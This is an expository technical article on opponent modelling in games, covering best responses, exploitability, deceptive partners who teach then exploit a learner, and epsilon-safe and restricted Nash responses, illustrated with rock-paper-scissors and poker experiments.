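# Exploiting a model of a partner safely, and partners who mislead the model

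## Partner models, best responses and guaranteed payoffs

Partner modelling, which most of the literature calls opponent modelling or agent modelling, means estimating how another agent behaves and choosing one's own actions to suit the estimate. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Poker players and negotiators model one another, and since about 1950 mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out procedures that do it mechanically. The agent that forms the estimate is the *modeller*. The other agent is its *partner*, even if their interests conflict; *opponent* fits only where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. A modeller with an accurate estimate can earn more than it would by playing cautiously, but an inaccurate estimate can lead to large losses, and some partners have reason to make the estimate inaccurate.

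The forum post *rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* gives a small example. Its author had seen a chart of how people play the game. According to the post, 35% of players open with rock, and 50% of men do. The author therefore challenged a friend, planning to play paper, which beats rock. The friend had seen the same chart, guessed that the author had too, and played scissors, which beats paper. The chart may well have been right about players in general, but it was wrong about this friend, who was using his own model of the author.

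### Strategies, estimates and types

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose an action at the same time. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a tie. In a *repeated game*, the same players play the same game repeatedly. Each player sees what the other did and can base its next action on the whole history. The modeller can use this history as data, but a partner who suspects it is being modelled can choose its actions to shape that data.

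A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each action, and the player picks an action at random with those probabilities. Always picking paper is a mixed strategy that gives paper probability 1. The expected payoff of one mixed strategy against another is the average of the payoffs for all combinations of actions, weighted by the probability of each combination.

A *partner model* is the modeller's estimate of its partner's strategy. The oldest way to build one is to count the partner's actions. In fictitious play, which McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, treat as typical of many opponent modellers, the modeller takes the frequencies of the partner's past actions as its mixed strategy and plays whatever does best against it. Estimates from few observations are unreliable, so Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling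 in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, started their poker program with imaginary observations of a sound opponent, which real observations gradually outweigh. For example, a modeller playing rock-paper-scissors might start with 30 imaginary rounds, split equally among the three actions. If the partner then plays 10 rocks, 5 papers and 5 scissors, the modeller estimates 40% rock, although rock made up half of the real rounds. After 2,000 real rounds in the same proportions, the estimate is just under 50%.

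A modeller may instead list possible partners and attach a probability to each. Each possible partner is a *type*, a set of fixed private characteristics, such as payoffs, a goal or a decision rule, that determines how the partner behaves. For example, a buyer who privately puts a high value on a house is a different type from one who puts a low value on it, and the two will haggle differently. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be a rock type, who plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, or a scissors type, who plays rock 25%, paper 25% and scissors 50%. The rock type is twice as likely to play rock, so after the partner plays rock once, the odds are two to one in favour of the rock type, and after a second rock they are four to one. The modeller's forecast for the next round is the average of the two types' strategies, weighted by those odds. If the real partner is neither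 type, the probabilities will still settle, and they may strongly favour one of the two.

### The best response and the guarantee

The chart's figure for men, with the remainder split evenly, gives a partner model of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. A *best response* is a strategy that earns the most against a given partner strategy. Paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round. Rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25. No mixture of the three can earn more than paper alone, because a mixture earns a weighted average of these figures.

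| Modeller's strategy | If the model is right | If the partner always plays rock | If the partner always plays paper | If the partner always plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Always scissors | −0.25 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each with probability 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Always playing paper earns the partner's frequency of rock minus its frequency of scissors. If the partner plays rock 35% of the time, the chart's figure for players in general, and again splits the rest evenly between paper and scissors, the gain falls from 0.25 a round to 0.025. If the partner switches to always playing scissors, paper loses 1 a round.

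Uniform play, which gives each action a probability of one third, earns 0 on average against everyone, because whatever the partner picks, one of three equally likely replies wins, one loses and one ties. Two players who both play uniformly are in *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that each one's strategy is a best response to the other's. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, though its strategies may have to be mixed.

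The *safety value* is the highest expected payoff that an agent can guarantee itself whatever its partner does. In rock-paper-scissors it is 0. If the modeller plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, its expected payoff is p − s against rock, s − r against paper and r − p against scissors. These payoffs add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless all three are zero, which happens only when r, p and s are equal. No strategy can therefore guarantee more than 0, and only uniform play guarantees 0. The *exploitability* of a strategy is how far its worst-case expected payoff falls below the safety value. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1. The strategy that the model attributes to the partner has an exploitability of 0.25, which is the expected payoff the modeller hopes to get.

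The guarantee applies only to the average payoff. A uniform player can lose ten rounds in a row, and over 100 rounds its total will typically be about eight points above or below zero.

Uniform play also has a drawback, since it makes no use of evidence about the opponent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that in any game, a player may do better by exploiting an opponent's perceived weaknesses than by following a fixed equilibrium. Against someone who always plays rock, equilibrium play earns 0 a round on average, while playing paper would earn 1. Ganzfried and Sandholm give a poker example in which the opponent folds every hand. Always raising then does far better than any equilibrium strategy, which sometimes folds bad cards.

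McCracken and Bowling measured how much a player gives up by settling for the guaranteed payoff against a more varied field. They used the entries from the first International RoShamBo Programming Competition (RoShamBo is another name for rock-paper-scissors), 24 programs that modelled their opponents and one that played at random. Each program played 1,000 rounds against every other, and they ran the whole tournament 50 times. The random player came 20th of 25. Most of the modellers scored more than the guaranteed payoff, but five finished with negative totals and would have done better to choose at random. How much a program gains from modelling depends on its opponents, and against a field of uniform players no program can expect to score more than 0.

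*Safe exploitation* means trying to gain from a partner model while keeping expected loss within a stated limit. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes the strict version, in which the limit is zero and the player tries to exploit weaknesses while guaranteeing an expected payoff of at least the value of the game. Looser versions accept a small, capped loss in return for a larger possible gain. If the player sets no limit, its exposure depends on what the learned model implies, and *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) makes this point about a whole line of learning-based methods. Even the strict guarantee requires computing the equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini point out that successful programs for large games such as no-limit Texas hold'em work from a simplified version of the game, so they only approximate the safe strategy.

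### Where equilibrium play stops being safe

Rock-paper-scissors is *zero-sum*, meaning that the two players' payoffs always add up to zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees the modeller at least the equilibrium payoff. At equilibrium, the opponent is already doing as well as it can against the modeller's strategy. Because the opponent's gains are the modeller's losses, any other behaviour by the opponent leaves the modeller with the same payoff or a higher one. In these games, the equilibrium payoff equals the safety value.

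In a *mixed-interest* game (usually called general-sum), the players' interests partly conflict and partly agree, as when two firms both want a deal but differ over the price. In a *common-payoff* game, every player receives the same amount, as in a team. The argument for the floor fails at the second step in both kinds of game, because a partner who is doing the best it can for itself is not necessarily doing its worst to the modeller. It may be able to leave the modeller much worse off, by mistake or on purpose.

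Hawk-Dove, a standard mixed-interest game, shows how far the payoff can fall. Each player either presses its claim (hawk) or yields (dove). Chang and Kaelbling (2001) use the game to illustrate the trouble with multiple equilibria. In two of its equilibria, one player presses and the other yields, and players who fail to settle on the same one can both get 0. Suppose that a hawk facing a dove gets 3 and the dove gets 1, that two doves get 2 each, and that two hawks get 0 each. A modeller who follows the equilibrium it prefers plays hawk and expects 3. If the partner also follows the equilibrium it prefers, both play hawk and get 0. Yielding would have secured 1, the game's safety value, so hawk has an exploitability of 1 even though it is an equilibrium strategy.

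Randomising does not fix this. Hawk-Dove with these payoffs has a further equilibrium in which each player plays hawk half the time and both expect 1.5. If the modeller mixes in this way, the partner earns 1.5 from either hawk or dove, so it can play hawk in every round without lowering its own payoff. The modeller's payoff then drops to 0.5, half of what it could have guaranteed by always playing dove. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because the modeller's payoff changes only if the partner's does too.

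The guarantee also looks odd in common-payoff games, where a partner who lowers your payoff lowers their own. Suppose two people approach each other in a narrow corridor, and each steps to their own left or right. If both step left or both step right, they pass and each gets 1; otherwise they collide and each gets 0. "Both left" and "both right" are equilibria, but a walker who follows one while the partner follows the other gets 0. Choosing a side by coin toss guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5, which is the most any strategy can guarantee. However, the coin toss protects against a partner who tries to collide, even though that partner would also get 0, and it gives up half the payoff that two walkers with a decent model of each other could get.

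Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy need not be safe, and a safe strategy may be a poor one. McCracken and Bowling criticize worst-case play for assuming that the partner is both optimal and hostile. When the partner is neither, the player can end up with much less than the game allows. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* goes further and argues that Nash equilibrium has no compelling theoretical justification in any class of games other than two-player zero-sum games. However, Damer and Gini warn that in general-sum games, too, a best response to an inaccurate prediction can leave an agent open to exploitation.

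### Honest error and deliberate manipulation

A partner model can be wrong by chance, even when nobody has tried to distort it. A partner who plays rock-paper-scissors uniformly at random will show rock ten or more times in twenty rounds about 9% of the time, and a modeller who counts moves will then see a lean towards rock that isn't there. This mistake does not lower the modeller's expected payoff while the partner keeps playing uniformly, since every reply to uniform play earns 0 on average. The modeller does worse only if the partner notices the repeated papers and exploits them. Noise in the observations can cause the same error.

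Wrong assumptions do more lasting damage. Fictitious play assumes that the partner draws from the same fixed distribution in every round, and McCracken and Bowling observe that a partner whose behaviour changes, even in a very simple way, can make it do arbitrarily badly. They add that every modeller needs assumptions, because there are too many possible partners to cover. A perfect model of another perfect modeller would also have to contain that agent's model of the first, and so on without end. The chart reader wrongly assumed that the friend would not foresee what a reader of the chart would do. The friend had staged nothing and had made no earlier moves for anyone to learn from, so the mistake lay in the assumption.

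Manipulation is different because the partner produces the evidence in order to have it believed. The partner plays rock half the time until the modeller settles on paper, then switches to scissors. It loses 0.25 a round before the switch, then wins 1 a round until the modeller stops playing paper. The literature calls this the *get-taught-and-exploited problem* and traces the name to the computer scientist Tuomas Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007). Ganzfried and Sandholm describe it as the risk that an opponent plays a certain way for several rounds to trick the exploiter, and then exploits the exploiter.

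The manipulator needs some idea of how the modeller learns, which may not be hard to get if the modeller uses a standard method. *The Optimal Strategy Against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games* (Guo and Mu, 2023) studies a widely used learning rule that shifts probability towards actions that would have done well so far. The history of play determines the learner's next mixed strategy, so a partner who knows the rule can always predict it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) treats manipulating the learner as an optimisation problem, for learners whose behaviour depends only on how often the partner has chosen each action.

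Error and manipulation call for different remedies. More observations reduce chance error, provided that the partner keeps to one strategy. Against a manipulator, more observations from the teaching phase only make the modeller more confident in a pattern that the partner plans to abandon. The modeller often cannot tell which case it is in. A partner who switches from rock to scissors because it has learned something, or because its goals have changed, leaves the same record of moves as one who planned the switch from the first round. In either case, the modeller loses 1 a round for as long as it keeps playing paper.

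## What goes wrong when the partner model is mistaken

A partner model can be wrong even when the partner isn't trying to deceive anyone. The modeller may have seen too little play, or the partner may have changed since. The modeller's list of possible types may leave out the real one, and in games such as poker the modeller often never sees the partner's cards. Such errors alone can turn a profitable best response into a losing one, and staged behaviour adds further dangers.

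### How much a wrong model can cost

The *total variation distance* d between two mixed strategies is the share of probability that must move between actions to turn one strategy into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each action. Let D be the modeller's highest possible payoff minus its lowest. If the partner's strategy changes by a distance d, the expected payoff of any fixed strategy of the modeller changes by at most Dd, because at worst the payoff on the moved share falls from the highest to the lowest.

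Write u(x, y) for the expected payoff of strategy x against partner strategy y. Let b be the best response to the model and b* the best response to the partner's true strategy. Then

u(b*, truth) ≤ u(b*, model) + Dd ≤ u(b, model) + Dd ≤ u(b, truth) + 2Dd.

The first and last steps switch between the true partner and the model, and each switch changes the payoff by at most Dd. The middle step holds because no response earns more against the model than b. The best response to the model therefore falls short of the true best response by at most 2Dd.

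Suppose the modeller in rock-paper-scissors uses the earlier model of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, but the partner actually plays 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. The two strategies differ by d = 0.25, and payoffs run from −1 to 1, so D = 2 and the bound is 1. The modeller plays paper, expecting to win 0.25 a round, but loses an average of 0.25 a round. Rock would have earned 0.25, so the shortfall is 0.5, half the bound.

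In some games, the shortfall equals the bound. In the corridor game, two walkers get 1 if they step to the same side and 0 if they collide. Suppose the modeller thinks the partner is equally likely to step left or right, and happens to pick left. If the partner actually steps left 40% of the time, the modeller earns 0.4 on average but could have earned 0.6 by picking right. Here d is 0.1 and D is 1, so the shortfall of 0.2 equals 2Dd.

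*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* uses a similar argument to conclude that a slightly wrong model makes a best response only slightly worse. That is right about payoffs against the partner's actual strategy, but *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) points out that best responses do not vary continuously with the forecast, so a forecast very close to the truth may still produce a different action. The best response to 34% rock, 33% paper and 33% scissors is paper every time. If scissors has the 34% instead, the best response is rock every time. Confusing the two loses only 0.02 a round, but the modeller is playing a single action with an exploitability of 1, and the bound does not limit the loss if the partner reacts.

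### Too few observations, or old ones

Against a partner who always plays 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors, the frequencies observed over 100 rounds typically differ from the true probabilities by a d of about 0.05. The bound on the shortfall is then about 0.2 a round, and halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The modeller usually does much better than this. After 100 rounds it has about a 97% chance of choosing paper, the best response, because the partner's bias is large and there are only three actions.

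Mistakes in the model are harder to avoid in poker. *Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2005) puts the size of limit Texas Hold'em at about 10<sup>18</sup> states, and notes that a match against a human may last only two or three hundred hands. Most situations will never have come up, so the modeller has to fill the gaps with assumptions. A best response to the model can make matters worse, because it steers play towards the situations that look most profitable, including some that look profitable only because the model is wrong about them.

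Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, measured how scarce data affected counter-strategies against an overly aggressive poker program based on an earlier one called Orange. They computed counter-strategies that relied on their model of the program to different degrees. When the model came from fewer than 100,000 games, relying on it more reduced the winnings from the program and increased what a worst-case opponent could win. The choice of games also mattered. A million games of the program against itself were useless because they contained no evidence about situations that it avoided in self-play. A million games against a crude opponent that never folded worked much better because that opponent forced the program into those situations.

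More data can even hurt if the partner changes. Suppose the partner plays mostly rock, as above, for 100 rounds and then changes to 25% rock, 25% paper and 50% scissors. A modeller that counts every round equally goes on playing paper until scissors makes up a third of its record. This takes about 50 rounds, and the modeller loses an average of 0.25 in each. If the change comes after 1,000 rounds of mostly rock, the delay is about 500 rounds. Counting only the latest 60 rounds cuts the delay to about 20, but such a small sample makes chance errors more likely again. Southey and colleagues assumed a fixed opponent and acknowledged that this was unrealistic. They reported that even the most successful poker modellers of the time did the same or used simple remedies such as giving old hands less weight.

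### When the true type is not on the list

A modeller that assigns probabilities to a list of types can learn much faster than one that counts actions. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey of the field, reports that the probabilities often point to the true type after only a few observations, provided the list contains that type or one similar enough.

The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a more general condition in 1993, which *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) summarises. Forecasts come arbitrarily close to the partner's real play if the modeller gives positive probability to every event that really has positive probability. This is stricter than it looks because events include long-run frequencies. A modeller whose candidates play rock either 20% or 60% of the time gives no probability to a long-run frequency of 40%, and so fails the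 condition if the partner really plays rock that often.

An example from Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, shows what happens then. The modeller considers three strategies for its opponent in rock-paper-scissors:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 40% | 40% | Scissors |
| Second | 60% | 30% | 10% | Paper |
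| Third | 20% | 30% | 50% | Rock |

The real opponent plays uniformly. As the rounds accumulate, the probability of the first candidate approaches 1, although the opponent is none of the three. This error does no harm against uniform play. Suppose instead that the opponent plays 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. After 300 rounds in those proportions, a modeller that began with equal probabilities is 99.7% sure of the first candidate, and more rounds make it surer. It plays scissors, expecting to win 0.2 a round, but loses 0.1 a round on average.

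*Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats this as a general property of learners whose set of models excludes the truth. Their beliefs settle on the models with the smallest *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the truth, and they play a best response to those models. The divergence is the average difference between the log probabilities that the true process and the model assign to what happens. The closest model by this measure may not be useful. In the example, all three candidates are at the same total variation distance, 0.2, from the real strategy, and the second would have led the modeller to play paper, the correct reply. The updating rule only compares the candidates with one another, so it can't detect that they all fit badly. A modeller that checked its forecasts against the record would notice that rock came up twice as often as predicted.

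*Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* shows that a modeller with a wrong list of partner types can still complete its task optimally, in a certain sense, if a formal equivalence called bisimulation holds between the process it imagines and the real one.

### Best responses to the wrong poker program

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) tested how much a best response to one modelled opponent wins against a different opponent. The players played two-player limit Texas Hold'em, in which they bet fixed amounts on hidden cards over four rounds. Winnings were measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand, where a small bet is the fixed amount for the first two rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750 on this scale.

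In their method, *frequentist best response*, they first recorded a program's play, typically for five million hands, against a trivial opponent that called and raised with equal probability. They then assigned each of the program's decisions to a situation in a simplified game, which treats similar hands as the same, and used the frequency of each action in each situation as the model. Where they had no observations, they assumed the program would call. Finally, they computed the best response to this model within the simplified game.

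Seven responses, each built to counter a different program, played against all seven programs and against CFR5, a near-equilibrium program that used the same simplified game.

| Strategy | Against the program it was built for | Against A60 | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −129 |
| Response to PsOpti6 | 330 | −68 | −14 |
| Response to A60 | 2,170 | 2,170 | −142 |
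| Response to A80 | 1,048 | −557 | −148 |
| Response to S1239 | 106 | −89 | 3 |
| Response to S1399 | 118 | −48 | −11 |
| Response to S2298 | 33 | −50 | 2 |
| CFR5 (near-equilibrium) | – | 93 | 56 |

Each response beat its intended opponent by more than CFR5 did. But the response to A60 lost to each of the other seven opponents, by 472 on average. Every response built for another program lost to A60, even though A60 was a very weak program, a failed earlier attempt at exploitive play. CFR5 lost to none of the opponents, and its average of 56, which includes a score of 0 against itself, was higher than any best response's.

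Even a small mismatch between the model and the partner reduced winnings substantially. S1239 and S1399 were computed with the same method on the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the computation ran. The response built for S1399 won 75 against S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the response built for S1239.

The averages count all eight opponents equally, so they describe a modeller that is usually wrong about whom it faces. Suppose instead that the modeller gives its favoured opponent probability p and divides the rest equally among the other seven. On these results, the response to A60 beats CFR5 in expectation once p exceeds about 20%, because A60 is so easy to exploit. For S1239, which plays close to equilibrium, p has to exceed about 64%. An unreliable model can therefore be worth using against a very weak opponent, but the model has to be good against a strong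 one because there is little to win. Johanson and colleagues ran the test to motivate restricted Nash responses, which allow for a wrong model and avoided most of these losses in the same tournament.

The 2Dd bound guarantees little in a game like this. Each round allows at most four bets, and bets in the last two rounds are twice as large, so a player can win or lose up to 24 small bets in a hand. That makes D 48,000 in the table's units. Guaranteeing a shortfall below 100 would require a d of about 0.001 or less, measured over complete plans for playing a hand.

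### Cards that stay hidden

The 2007 experimenters could see both players' cards, which a real player usually cannot. If somebody folds, the hand ends and the cards stay hidden, so the modeller knows what its opponent did but not what cards the opponent had. Players reveal their cards only at a *showdown*, when neither has folded by the end of the betting.

Southey and colleagues dealt with folded hands by considering every set of cards that the opponent could have held. For each set, they multiplied the probabilities of the observed actions under a candidate strategy, then added up the results to measure how well that strategy explained the hand. In a small example from *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, the opponent gets a king or a jack with equal probability and makes a big or a small bet. In the modeller's prior counts, the opponent bets big with 10 kings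 out of 13 and with 4 jacks out of 13. If the opponent now bets big and the card stays hidden, the chance that it was a jack is 2 in 7. Seeing a jack would have raised the modeller's estimate of how often the opponent bets big with a jack from 0.308 to 0.357. Because the card is hidden, the estimate moves only 2/7 of the way, to 0.322.

However, no amount of such data will show how the opponent plays each card. An opponent who bets big with every king and never with a jack makes big bets half the time, and so does one who ignores the card and tosses a coin. The modeller, who always holds a queen in this game, should fold to the first and call the second. Folding to a $10 bet loses the $1 already in the pot, while calling loses $11 against the first opponent and breaks even on average against the second.

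Ganzfried calls a method *consistent* if its model approaches the true strategy of an opponent who never changes strategy. He also found that the usual Bayesian methods for poker are not consistent, because they draw a small number of strategies at random before play and then only adjust the probabilities of those. The probability generally concentrates on one wrong strategy, as in the rock-paper-scissors example. Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the one that is most probable given the prior and the observations. He formulates this search as a *convex* problem, in which any local optimum is also a global one, so a standard step-by-step search can find the answer.

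He compared the methods in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, against 100 random opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end, the new method was earning $0.573 a hand, compared with $0.576 for a perfect model. The three older methods, each with ten sampled strategies, earned $0.557, $0.547 and $0.537, and the best equilibrium strategy earned $0.173. Inconsistency thus cost at most 7% of the attainable winnings, and even the inconsistent models earned far more than equilibrium play. But the opponents were random and the game was tiny, and ten samples cover much less of a large game. The new method also requires that every relevant decision keep coming up and that different strategies leave different evidence. The king-and-jack game with hidden cards fails the second condition.

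Guo (2026), in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring*, examines what happens when a modeller estimates how an opponent plays each card from showdowns alone. The estimate converges to the opponent's behaviour in hands that reach a showdown. An opponent who folds 60% of weak hands to a final bet will appear never to fold them, because every fold is missing from the sample, and observing more hands only makes the modeller more certain of the wrong figure.

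The remedy is to play some hands so that every hand the opponent does not fold goes to a showdown. The modeller can then infer the folds by subtraction. If the opponent holds a weak hand half the time, and shows one after calling in 20% of all hands, it must have folded one in the other 30%. Such probing can lower the modeller's payoff, because it means staying in with cards that the modeller would otherwise fold. Guo asks how often a modeller can reach the decision it wants to observe while keeping its worst-case expected payoff within a fixed allowance of what its starting strategy guarantees. He calls the highest attainable rate the *safe observation capacity*. Under his conditions, the number of hands needed is inversely proportional to this capacity, and halving the margin of error takes about four times as many hands. If the starting strategy never reaches the decision, halving a small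 allowance doubles the number of hands needed.

In a simulated endgame of Texas Hold'em with antes of one chip, Guo let the modeller risk up to half a chip a hand. One opponent folded too often in the last betting round. After a million hands, the modeller could certify a gain of 0.485 chips a hand over its starting guarantee using public actions alone. Setting aside 80% of the hands for probes raised the certified gain to 0.692. With a risk limit of only 0.1 chips, the gains were 0.174 without probes and 0.271 with them. In a second simulation, the opponent's mistakes left every public frequency unchanged, so the modeller could certify no gain from public data, however many hands it saw. Probing recovered most of what the modeller could safely win. These results assume that the opponent plays the same way throughout. A million hands is also several thousand times as many as Southey and colleagues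 expected from a match against a human.

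## Exploiting a model under a limit on worst-case loss

A modeller that only partly trusts its partner model can play a strategy between the safe one and the best response. Researchers have developed such compromises mostly for two-player zero-sum games, where equilibrium play is safe. The simplest compromise, which Johanson and Bowling use as a baseline, is to flip a biased coin before each game and play the best response on heads and an equilibrium strategy on tails.

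The earlier rock-paper-scissors model predicts 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Suppose the modeller plays paper with probability q and otherwise picks uniformly. On average, it gains q/4 a round if the model is right and loses q a round if the opponent always plays scissors. The expected gain is therefore a quarter of the worst-case loss, and a better-chosen strategy can double that ratio.

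### How much gain a given risk can buy

McCracken and Bowling proposed choosing the acceptable risk first. A strategy is *epsilon-safe* if its exploitability is at most ε (epsilon), a limit the modeller sets. An *epsilon-safe best response* is the epsilon-safe strategy that earns the most against the model. Only equilibrium strategies qualify when ε is 0, while a large enough ε makes the result an ordinary best response.

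If the modeller in rock-paper-scissors plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, its gain against the model is (p − s)/4. It loses r − s against an opponent who always plays paper, and p − r against one who always plays scissors. An epsilon-safe strategy keeps each of these losses to at most ε. Their sum, p − s, is therefore at most 2ε, so the gain is at most ε/2. The modeller achieves this maximum by playing rock with probability 1/3, paper with 1/3 + ε and scissors with 1/3 − ε. Once ε reaches 1/3, the modeller no longer plays scissors, and any further increase in ε raises the maximum gain by only an eighth of that increase.

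| Exploitability | Best strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Gain against the model | Gain from mixing uniform play with paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/24 |
| 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 2/3 | 1/6, 5/6, 0 | 5/24 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The coin-flip mixture wins less against the model than the limit on worst-case loss allows. When its exploitability is 1/3, it loses 1/3 a round to constant scissors but breaks even against constant paper. The best strategy with the same exploitability loses 1/3 a round to either. Exploitability measures only the worst-case loss, so losing to paper as well doesn't increase it, and accepting that loss lets the modeller drop scissors, its worst action against the model.

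Finding an epsilon-safe best response directly is hard in larger games. McCracken and Bowling applied the idea only to rock-paper-scissors, and Johanson and colleagues considered that method infeasible even for moderately sized games.

### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues found a way to get such strategies from an ordinary equilibrium computation. In their example, a modeller knows an old version of a program and expects the new version to play 75% of hands in the same way, but doesn't know how it will play the other 25%. This defines a new game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and plays freely otherwise. A *restricted Nash response* is the modeller's strategy in a Nash equilibrium of that game. When p is 0, it is an equilibrium strategy of the original game, and when p is 1, it is a best response to the model.

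The modified game starts by randomly choosing between two copies of the original game. With probability p, it chooses the copy in which the opponent's choices all follow the model. Otherwise, it chooses the copy in which the opponent decides for itself. Only the opponent knows which copy was chosen, so the modeller needs one strategy that works for both. Any method for solving zero-sum games can then find the equilibrium. Johanson and colleagues used regret minimisation, in which two simulated players play the game repeatedly and shift towards the actions that would have done better. Computing each response took less than a day on a single 2.4 GHz processor.

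The free opponent responds to the modeller's compromise, not to the original game. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that this makes the problem harder than finding a best response to a mixture of the model and an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, if the model favours rock, so does the mixture, however little weight the model gets. The best response to the mixture is to play paper every time, which has an exploitability of 1.

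Every restricted Nash response is an ε-safe best response for some ε. To prove this, let u(x, y) be the expected payoff of the modeller's strategy x against the opponent's strategy y, v the safety value and m the model. Let x* be a restricted Nash response for some p between 0 and 1, y* the opponent's free play in the same equilibrium, and ε the exploitability of x*.

1. The opponent has no choice in the first copy, so it puts all its effort into the second, where y* does as much damage to x* as any strategy can. Therefore u(x*, y*) = v − ε.
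2. The modeller's strategy x* is a best response to the opponent's combined play. For any other strategy x, p·u(x*, m) + (1 − p)(v − ε) ≥ p·u(x, m) + (1 − p)·u(x, y*).
3. If x is also epsilon-safe, it earns at least v − ε against anything, including y*. The right-hand side is then at least p·u(x, m) + (1 − p)(v − ε).
4. Both sides now contain (1 − p)(v − ε). Cancelling it and dividing by p leaves u(x*, m) ≥ u(x, m).

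Therefore, no strategy that is at most as exploitable as x* earns more than x* against the model. If p is 1, this follows immediately because x* is a best response to the model.

A similar comparison bounds the exploitability ε. An equilibrium strategy of the original game would earn at least v in both copies, and x* does at least as well overall. If G is the amount by which x* beats v against the model, then pG − (1 − p)ε ≥ 0, so ε is at most Gp/(1 − p). Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) state this link between p and the permitted risk in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. When p is 0.5, the modeller can risk at most the amount it hopes to gain, and when p is 0.9, it can risk up to nine times that amount.

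In the rock-paper-scissors example, the response changes at two values of p. Below 2/3, the model's rocks make up less than a third of the opponent's combined play, and the free part can add papers and scissors until the total is uniform. Nothing beats uniform play, so the modeller also plays uniformly. Between 2/3 and 8/9, there are too many rocks for the free part to balance, and the modeller plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. This response gains 1/6 against the model and has an exploitability of 1/3. Above 8/9, paper is the best action even if the free part always plays scissors, so the modeller always plays paper, which gains 1/4 against the model and has an exploitability of 1.

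p therefore controls exploitability only coarsely. Raising p from 0.66 to 0.67 raises the exploitability from 0 to 1/3. A modeller with a particular limit has to solve the game for several values of p and measure the exploitability of each result. If the limit falls in a gap between two exploitabilities, the modeller can mix the responses on either side. Here, mixing uniform play with the strategy of 1/3 rock and 2/3 paper gives the best strategy for every limit between 0 and 1/3.

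The theorem requires an exact solution of the modified game, and the strategy is the best of its kind only against the model. If the model is wrong, the modeller still has a cap on its worst-case loss but is not guaranteed any gain.

### Restricted responses in poker

Johanson and colleagues had tested unrestricted best responses against seven poker programs in a tournament of limit Texas Hold'em. They then repeated the tournament with restricted responses to the same programs, choosing p for each response so that its exploitability was about 0.1 small bets per hand.

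| Restricted response to | Won from that program | Worst result | Average over all eight opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 85 | −23 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 234 | −28 | 57 |
| A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |
| A80 | 293 | −29 | 46 |
| S1239 | 111 | −20 | 59 |
| S1399 | 112 | −24 | 58 |
| S2298 | 31 | −11 | 54 |
| CFR5 (near-equilibrium) | – | 0 | 56 |

Each restricted response did worst against CFR5. None lost more than 45 to any opponent, whereas several unrestricted responses had lost hundreds. The restricted response to A60 won 582 from A60, compared with 2,170 for the unrestricted response and 93 for CFR5.

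That response also had the highest average in the tournament, 78, but mostly because of its result against A60. Against the other seven opponents it averaged about 7, while CFR5 averaged 51. Suppose the modeller thinks it faces A60 with probability q and considers the other seven equally likely. On these results, the restricted response beats CFR5 in expectation once q exceeds about 8%, and the unrestricted response does so once q exceeds about 20%. Above roughly 23%, the unrestricted response is the best of the three.

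Against stronger opponents, restricting the response reduced winnings little or not at all. The restricted response to S1239 won 111 from it, slightly more than the 106 won by the unrestricted response. The restricted response to S1399, a closely related program, won 105 from S1239, so a slightly wrong model reduced winnings by only 6. With unrestricted responses, the same error had reduced winnings by about 30%. Johanson and colleagues explain that the restriction makes the response concentrate on general weaknesses, which similar programs share.

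They also gave a program four of these responses and let it learn during a match of 1,000 hands which one worked best. The program had no model of its opponents, the competition programs Bluffbot and Monash, but it won more from them than a near-equilibrium strategy did. A program choosing among four unrestricted responses did poorly.

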